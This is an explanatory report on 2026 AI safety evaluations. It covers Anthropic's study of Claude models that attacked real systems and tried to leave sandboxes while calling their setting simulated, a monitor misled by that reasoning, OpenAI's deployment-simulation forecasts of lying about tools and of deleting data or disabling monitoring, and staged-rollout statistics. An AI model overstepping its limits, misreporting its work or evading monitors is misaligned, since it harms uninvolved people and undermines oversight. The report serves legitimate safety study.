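The first search found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic hasn't reported how many of the runs combined an open connection with a task the model couldn't finish, so the failure rate under those conditions is unknown. In a separate test that summer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. For Mythos 5, at least, the failure may have been rare in the first search mainly because few runs met the conditions for it.

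### Why Anthropic changed its reading

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The instructions had ruled out internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for a model to think real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about more advanced models because the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped when it recognized a real company.

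By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models showed two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. The company also conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

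Part of the new evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results the original had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 percent of these results likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labeled only 1 percent as real. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

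Some of that gap is reasonable, because the original had read instructions that ruled out internet access and the copies hadn't. But even a strong starting belief should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose a model starts out 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and each new observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of 99 to 1 halve each time, so after seven observations the real internet is more likely. Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. Its observations weren't independent, since a perfect replica of the internet would produce all of them, but it never systematically tested whether it was in one.

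Researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the time it published the malicious software, about 1,300 actions later, it almost never did. It acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13 percent otherwise. When it said there was some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the statement in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7 percent.

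### Changing the evidence

These answers show what the model said about its situation, but not whether its stated belief caused the attack. To test that, Anthropic used resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded transcript to see what it does next. Before restarting, the researchers edited one piece of evidence in the transcript to see whether the model's behavior changed.

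| Model | What researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to its plan | It said the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often, around 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that a system was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
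| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, and 40% if three turns followed it |
| Research model | Put a statement that the situation was real into its reasoning | It backed off every time, up from 5.5% |
| Research model | Allowed it to end an impossible task without a penalty | It quit every time soon after its target went down |
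| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | It engaged the company's site 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice forbidding access | It engaged the site 23% of the time, almost always just to read |

Milder evidence that its environment was real changed what Mythos 5 said but left its actions about the same. If the model had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, evidence that made it doubt this should have reduced the attacks. The scope reminders suggest one reason its actions changed so little, which Anthropic calls momentum. A few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the effect of an instruction it would otherwise have obeyed.

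The research model's result gives less reason for optimism than there was in July. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have had about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions. If it kept reasoning the same way from one stretch to the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

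Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission to attack, so its behavior changed with a notice about permission but not with proof that the company was real. When researchers asked who had authorized the attack, it conceded every time that nobody had.

Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with a tool that describes it in words. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 points, and at 44 of them the tool's description indicated that something was real. This might mean that the model had doubts it didn't express. But the tool's descriptions can include fabricated details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

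Anthropic's researchers most trust the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because they have the most experience interpreting them. But resampling seems to be more convincing evidence of what drove the attacks, since it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Its main weakness is that each restarted run includes everything the model had already done, including its earlier harmful choices.

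*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap between what the model said and what it did in the UK institute's own incident, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. The researchers edited the summary from which the model resumed its work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that the person was real and had nothing to do with the test. With more edits, Mythos 5 more often agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

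Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the seven tested, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested.

### Repeating the exercise in simulation

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version of them. The model gets a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the permitted systems, and another AI simulates the rest of the world. Across 150 runs, the researchers counted how often a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. They also built coding tasks, unrelated to hacking, that a model couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the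 closed environment it is supposed to stay in.

| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

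Anthropic emphasizes that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5. But in the hacking exercise, they did no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, versions of which had attacked real systems. The coding results show a clearer improvement across generations. Anthropic warns that the percentages are not real-world rates, because the AI that runs the exercise tries to provoke bad behavior.

The replica's central weakness is that it is a simulation, so a model that calls it one is right. In every harmful run, the model had described something about the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. If the AI running the exercise writes unconvincing messages, the model's conclusion may be sensible.

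Suppose a model calls the replica a simulation in 60 percent of runs, does something harmful in half of those, and otherwise behaves well. It does harm in 30 percent of replica runs. That result would be the same whether the model would mistake the real internet for a simulation 60 percent of the time or 1 percent of the time, but in similar real situations it would do harm 30 percent of the time in the first case and 0.5 percent in the second.

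Recorded incidents are more useful here because the evidence in them is real. Anthropic started the newer models just before the harmful steps in the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts and asked whether the systems were real. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65 and 79 percent of its answers, respectively, while Mythos 5 did so in at most 22 percent. The newer models' behavior was less consistent. Opus 5 always declined to take the next harmful step in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never declined in the research model's, so a gate based on either transcript alone would have been very misleading about Opus 5. These results come from a single turn in the middle of another model's work, so they don't show what the newer models would have done from the start.

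The problem also occurs in OpenAI's models. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran simulated hacking exercises without OpenAI's usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra reached the most severe stage of an attack on outsiders in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke attacks, adding a sentence that said anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a large effect for such a small change, although 4 in 49 would still be far too many with a live connection.

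Souly and colleagues name awareness of the simulation as the main possible limitation of their results, and think it may have driven some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks. A model that suspects the people around it don't exist may behave worse than it would in real use, which is the opposite of the usual bias, where a model behaves better because it suspects a test. An evaluator who knows only that a model mentioned a test therefore can't tell whether the measured rate of bad behavior is too low or too high.

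### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic's pre-release alignment audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signs of being a simulation and had no solution within its scope. Neither condition is unusual, but it is hard to test every combination of conditions. If testers list 30 conditions that might matter, there are 4,060 ways to choose three of them. Anthropic has since added this combination to its tests, and is adapting them to include runs of thousands of turns and settings with several agents. As with Waymo's patches, tests built from past incidents will mainly catch failures that resemble those incidents.

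Anthropic also had a choice between two versions of Mythos 5, trained with and without tasks designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, so the tests couldn't show that it mattered. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers removing the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

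Milder signs had appeared in training too. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. In one case, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was in a sandbox, so a reviewer could easily have dismissed the episode. Automated reviewers can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

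Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has called its setting simulated. If applied too broadly, this rule would penalize a model for attacking the fictional company it was asked to attack. It makes more sense for actions outside the assigned scope, where the model should consider what happens if the setting is real. At one point in the replayed transcript, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 percent chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 percent when researchers asked why it was continuing. Even if the 5 percent estimate had been accurate, a model that went ahead at those odds would attack real systems in about 50 of every 1,000 such decisions.

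### The case that these were known failings

Anthropic considers the incidents serious but doesn't think they reveal a new kind of misalignment. The models stuck to their assigned tasks, worked alone and didn't try to hide what they had done. Earlier system cards had reported milder examples of the same behavior, such as Claude Fable 5 talking itself into price-fixing in a business exercise. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that its released safeguards would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

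Unlike Bostrom's patient schemer, these models did not hide what they were doing. They left a full written record, which Anthropic could use to reconstruct what happened. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, and the research model readily quit when researchers gave it the option, so a working exit might have prevented two of the four incidents.

The claim about narrow conditions is less convincing. Anthropic's own coding tasks included no instruction to attack anyone, and Mythos 5 still tried to leave its sandbox in 59 percent of runs. Those tasks were impossible by design, but real software work also includes broken tools, missing permissions and targets that disappear. It is also not very reassuring that the failing was familiar, since Anthropic had seen it in a mild form and had not predicted how much damage it could do over a long run with an open connection.

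Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in that summer's incidents, at several organizations, was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Monitoring, which Anthropic has since introduced, could well have stopped the attacks early, but it wouldn't have made the models less likely to attempt them.

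METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees, but had published no findings on them by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter piece of work that METR staff had published by then, relied entirely on Anthropic's August report. So far, nearly all the public evidence about what the models did in the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which built them, though it has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to analyze.

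## Replaying past conversations through an unreleased model

Deployment simulation tests an unreleased model on real conversations that users had with the current one. The new model writes the next reply in each conversation, and the share of its replies that go wrong serves as a forecast of its behavior after release. OpenAI included experimental estimates of this kind in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, then described the method in detail in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026). In the full study, Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases from the GPT-5 series.

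### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to the real service.
4. Have an automated auditor search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
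5. Fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model, and have it count each kind of misbehavior. These rates are the forecasts.
6. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

For example, a user might discuss a tax form with ChatGPT for three exchanges and then ask it to check a rate online. The new model receives the whole conversation, including the old model's replies, and writes its own answer. If it claims to have looked up the rate when it hasn't, the grader counts one case of lying about tools.

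As in shadow mode, the user never sees the new model's reply, so the user's next message responds to the old model. OpenAI mostly avoids scoring these mismatched exchanges by stopping after one reply, but it then doesn't observe how the rest of the conversation would have gone.

In deployment simulation, the grader judges each new reply directly, so it can count a mistake even if the old model made the same one. This is a clear advantage over shadow mode, which, as carmakers are thought to use it, misses any mistake that the software and the driver share.

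### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software, so the results may not hold for those uses. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, from hateful content to false claims of having finished a task.

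They compared deployment simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for its launch decisions, taken from real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered three changes of model and the nine categories for which OpenAI had such prompts. In 13 cases, a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92 percent), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

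Part of that gap comes from the extremism category. No model failed any of the difficult prompts about extremism, so those prompts gave no prediction for it, and the study counted all three cases as misses. Without those cases, deployment simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times. Using prompts that no model fails is a real weakness, but ten cases are too few to establish how large the remaining advantage is. For the 14 smaller changes, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about the same as coin flips.

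Predicting the actual rates is harder. For GPT-5.4, some forecasts were excellent and others were badly wrong:

| Behavior, per 100,000 replies | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

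Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low, the worst of the 20 forecasts. It implied that the behavior would nearly vanish, but the rate more than tripled.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Common kinds of misbehavior tend to stay common from one model to the next, so even a forecast that reuses the previous model's rates can score well. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. Reusing the old rates also gives a median error of about 1.5.

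The study's main test made the same comparison more formally. Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that their forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the actual number of incidents. The forecasts did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the prediction failed. Their gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled their loss on fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

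Williams and colleagues point out that the method does best where rates change substantially. By the simpler measure of how many times too high or too low a forecast was, its forecasts were more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and in 3 of the other 9. This is a fair defense, since developers most need to know about sudden rises. But nobody knows before release which categories will change, so developers can't rely on the forecasts only for those.

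The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also weren't finished before its release. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, made the simulation more realistic after the model came out, and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before looking at the real results. The new forecasts at first seemed slightly better than the old rates, but the team had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. With that error corrected, the new forecasts were no better than the old rates, and neither was the first set.

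The search for new misbehavior has succeeded once, in hindsight. Williams and colleagues report that their auditor would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before release if they had been using the method then. Calculator hacking was relatively common, so this is limited evidence that the auditor would find a rarer behavior.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real service. Once Williams and colleagues had real conversations from GPT-5.4, they separated these causes by replaying those conversations through GPT-5.4 itself. Any difference between the replayed rate and the real rate then had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. Comparing these results with those from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations showed the effect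 of the change in conversations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 30 of every 100,000 real replies. Replaying its own conversations gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, so the replay environment makes the estimate 3 times too low. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations gives 12, because the older conversations provoke the behavior 1.2 times as often. The two errors partly cancel, so the forecast is only 2.5 times too low.

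The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was generating replies with different software from the live service, and has since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulator but can't know in advance what people will ask. Using only the most recent conversations might reduce the other kind of error, since misbehavior rates also vary within a single deployment.

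A developer can measure the environment's error before release by replaying the current model's conversations through the current model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be chance, but several of those for misaligned behavior were too large to be.

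OpenAI then compared one simulation with another, so that faults affecting both models equally would cancel. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, would produce about 40 percent more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 30 percent fewer false claims about completed work. It counted a change as significant if there was less than a 10 percent probability of one that large occurring by chance. With 20 categories and no real changes, up to about two would pass that test by chance, so the smaller reported changes deserve some caution.

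OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The check after release is the most valuable part of the method, and a developer can lose the ability to do it each time it improves the simulator. Running a saved copy of the old version alongside the new one would solve this.

### Whether models recognize a replay

To find out whether models recognize replays as they do many artificial tests, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 produce answers in traditional tests, in real use and in replays. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from a test, and other copies searched its written reasoning for two signs of awareness:

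| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy judges the transcript to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model mentions that someone may be testing its alignment | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others will grade or oversee it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

All three rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real traffic. The separate copies classified 5.1 percent of replays as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations. The few real conversations they misclassified as tests mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

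The copies identified traditional tests largely by format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A replay has no such clues because a real user wrote the messages. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations, whereas in a real forecast a new model continues its predecessor's. A capable model might notice that it didn't write the earlier replies, though there is little sign of this so far. In the forecast for GPT-5.4, the model mentioned an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

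Even a perfect replay wouldn't expose a model that behaves well in any situation that might be a test.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model is an agent that can change things. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files, servers and the results of earlier calls. OpenAI can't recreate all of that as it was during the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm OpenAI is trying to predict.

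Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, its coding agent. The model playing the tools had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a recorded result when the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run commands
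- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

The original session also records temporary faults, such as a service that didn't respond. These are worth reproducing because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave. Two of the Claude models that attacked real systems in 2026 began looking elsewhere after losing access to their assigned targets.

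To measure realism, the team showed another model, acting as judge, a real ending and a simulated one for the same session and asked which was real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated ending half the time. It did so 11.6 percent of the time when the tool simulator had no aids and 49.5 percent with all four. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol as both the agent and the judge, OpenAI reports 42 percent, so a newer model can still find some differences.

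Such figures are averages, and the simulation is probably least realistic for the actions where realism matters most. The simulator can copy recorded results if the new agent runs the same tests as the old one, but if the new agent deletes a folder in cloud storage, there may be no recorded result to copy, and read-only access can't show what the deletion would break. The simulator then has to generate the consequences itself, which affects what the agent does next.

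The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol's internal use is the best evidence that the approach works. In simulation, the model more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring. OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. The check wasn't fully independent, because some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol that employees were already using. OpenAI released the model anyway, judging that such actions were still rare, and advised users to supervise it during long coding tasks.

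### Audits with public conversations

Outside evaluators usually can't use this method in full because real conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share what they wrote. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three GPT-5-series models.

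Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, which is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing but too weak to settle a close decision. An outside auditor could still use WildChat to spot a behavior that is ten times as common in one company's model as in another's.

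Auditors often can't see a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat may work better for OpenAI's models than for others, since its conversations came from ChatGPT. WildChat also contains ordinary chat, so it provides little evidence about agents.

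Another developer, Reflection AI, has adopted a small part of the approach. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the open model Beam mentions being tested when it takes safety tests and when it answers WildChat prompts. The rates were similar, except in tests that try to trick the model into breaking its rules. The comparison checks whether the tests look realistic, and Reflection doesn't use the replies to forecast how often Beam will misbehave.

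Reflection also used WildChat prompts to train Beam. If other developers do the same, public conversations could become less useful for audits, because a model may behave unusually well on the kind of prompts it trained on. Evaluators would then need new public collections, preferably ones that include tool use.

A separate project will replay moments from an agent's real work. Beam runs a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection AI's New York office, under spending limits that the testing company Andon Labs enforces. Reflection says Andon will turn selected moments into environments where it can run Beam and other models many times. This would allow fair comparisons between models in real situations. But because people will choose the moments, the results won't show how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use.

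### What replay still misses

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown kind of misbehavior takes more examples than measuring a known one. For their check after GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues assumed that the auditor would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 real conversations. Under that assumption, they could rule out only new kinds more common than about 2.9 per 100,000. A behavior just below that rate would occur about 28,000 times in a billion replies. The team suggests replaying dangerous kinds of conversation more often and correcting the estimates for it, as in importance sampling. Extreme-value forecasting might also help with failures that developers can already define.

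Replays provide little evidence about new abilities and uses, because people don't usually ask a chatbot for things it can't do. If the old model couldn't manage a bank account, its conversations contain few requests to do so, and the replay barely tests how the new model would handle other people's money. More replays wouldn't help, because they would come from the same traffic. OpenAI's tests cover a series of fairly similar models, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts would be after a large jump in ability. A developer adding a major new tool would need to write tests for it or release it to a few users first.

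**Effects over many turns.** In a replay, the new model continues a conversation in which its predecessor wrote the earlier replies. Suppose the new model flatters users slightly more in every reply. In real use, its earlier flattery would stay in the conversation and might encourage more, but in a replay it always follows the old model's less flattering replies. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. That is fairly reassuring about average rates, but it doesn't address harm that takes months to develop. The forecast for GPT-5.4's encouragement of emotional dependence was too low by a factor of three, which might reflect such a buildup, though the unrealistic environment probably caused at least part of the error.

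Several of OpenAI's categories depend on what the model writes in its private reasoning. Its definition of fabricating facts, for example, requires the reasoning to indicate that the information isn't true. If a model stops writing such things down, the grader may count fewer cases even though the model misleads users just as often. The check after release wouldn't reveal the problem because it uses the same grader, so the forecast and the measured rate would both be too low and would match.

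Differences in how much misbehavior the grader catches may already affect the results for GPT-6 Astra. According to its system card, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor, according to the news site Transformer, which quotes OpenAI as admitting that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". If the grader caught 80 percent of Sol's serious misbehavior and only 40 percent of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often.

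## Limiting exposure, monitoring and stopping

No test or forecast before release catches every failure, so developers also try to limit how much harm a failure does before somebody stops it. The expected number of failures before a halt is:

failure rate × daily exposure × days to detect and stop

If a system fails once in a million trips and its developer takes seven days to notice and halt it, a service with 1,000 trips a day should have 0.007 failures in that time. A service with a million trips a day should have 7. Cutting the delay helps as much as shrinking the service. Waymo's 450,000 rides a week, for comparison, come to about 64,000 a day:

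| Trips a day | Expected failures with a 7-day delay | With a 1-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| 64,000 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 0.04 |

If the developer learns of the fault only when a failure occurs, that failure also counts, so the seven-day totals for the smallest and largest services rise to about 1.007 and 8. A small service only delays the first failure, by nearly three years on average at 1,000 trips a day, but it makes a second failure before the halt very unlikely.

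Slow expansion therefore works well for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. If an AI that handles refunds gets one in 1,000 wrong, a shop that lets it handle 100 a day will see a mistake about every ten days. The customer complains, the shop pays the difference, and engineers can fix the fault long before the system handles 100,000 refunds a day.

The calculation is much less reassuring when one failure could be catastrophic, because the harm is already done when the delay begins. It is also misleading when copies fail together. An outage can stop a thousand cars within minutes, so even a one-hour delay is too long. And if a system behaves well until it has more freedom, its failure rate during the slow expansion is zero, and the developer can't use that rate to predict the later one.

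### The statistical case for growing slowly

Engineers can use Bayesian inference to combine a clean record with what they already knew about the system. They assign a starting probability to every possible failure rate and update those probabilities as evidence comes in. But hardly anyone can justify a complete set of starting probabilities, and these strongly affect the result when failures are rare.

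Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which asks for only a few beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose a developer has confidence θ that a car meets an ambitious target, a death rate of at most ε per mile, and wants to show that the rate is below some less ambitious limit p. After n miles without a death, the developer can have at least this much confidence:

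θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The formula assumes that a car that meets the target barely meets it, and that a car that misses it is barely worse than p. These two cases are the hardest to tell apart using clean miles.

Suppose p is the human death rate and the target, ε, is a hundredth of it. A developer with 90 percent confidence in the target starts with odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. A car just worse than human drivers has a 47 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while a car that meets the target will almost certainly do so. Driving that far without a death therefore slightly more than doubles the odds, to about 19 to 1. Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, requires 275 million miles. But a developer with only 10 percent confidence in the target would need 476 million.

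Software updates remove much of this advantage. If version A has driven its 69 million miles and the developer is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no further miles. If the developer is 99 percent certain, B needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles on A increase the number B needs, because the safer A looks, the more likely it is that B is less safe.

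Evidence from another setting has limited value too. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a car that has completed 200 clean scenarios in a new, somewhat easier setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in the car's safety only from 84.4 to 89.9 percent.

#### From past trips to future trips

Someone deciding whether to expand a fleet mostly wants to know whether it will get through the next few months without an accident. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate this directly. They make four assumptions:

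- Every trip has the same chance of a mishap, and one trip's outcome doesn't affect another's.
- The vehicle and the way people use it stay the same.
- Before operation starts, the developer has some confidence, P, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap.
- If there is a fault, it has whatever failure rate makes the forecast worst.

The minimum chance of a clean future then depends only on P and the ratio of future to past operation. With P at 92 percent, a clean record supports 95 percent confidence that the next five times as much operation will also be clean. Bishop and colleagues call this further amount the confidence horizon.

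The worst fault is one rare enough to have stayed hidden so far and common enough to appear soon. In this example, it has a 69 percent chance of staying hidden during past operation and an 11 percent chance of staying hidden during both past and future operation. The chance of a clean past is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.69, or 0.975. The chance that past and future are both clean is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.11, or 0.929. Dividing the second by the first gives a 95 percent chance of a clean future, given a clean past.

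Under Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 formula, an observer who starts with no view of a system's reliability would give it only a one-in-six chance of running without failure for a further period five times as long as the one already observed. The difference between this estimate and the developer's is due entirely to the developer's prior confidence.

A clean record covers less future time when the fleet is growing. With a constant fleet, two clean months cover the other ten months of a year, by the end of which total operation is six times what it was after two months. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching six times the total then takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long, so a clean year covers only the next 1.45 years. If the fleet doubles at regular intervals, the time covered levels off at about 2.6 doubling periods. A company that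 doubles its fleet every six months therefore never has a record that covers more than about the next 15 months.

Bishop and colleagues work through the early months of a road-car program. The developer is 80 percent confident that the car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometers, and wants at least a 90 percent chance of no mishap at each step. Those figures allow three times as much operation as the cars have already completed:

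| Month | Cars on the road | Total car-months without a mishap | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet stays at nine cars, the last allowance covers another 4.3 months. The calculation rounds a rate of one accident per 100 million kilometers down to zero. This is close enough for the first 100 car-months, because the cars drive a million kilometers in total and that rate adds only about 1 percent to the risk.

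*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument about aircraft. An aircraft type makes about 1,000 test flights and may make 100 million or more in service. The test flights can support a claim about a small fleet's first six months, but not about all the flights in service. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six.

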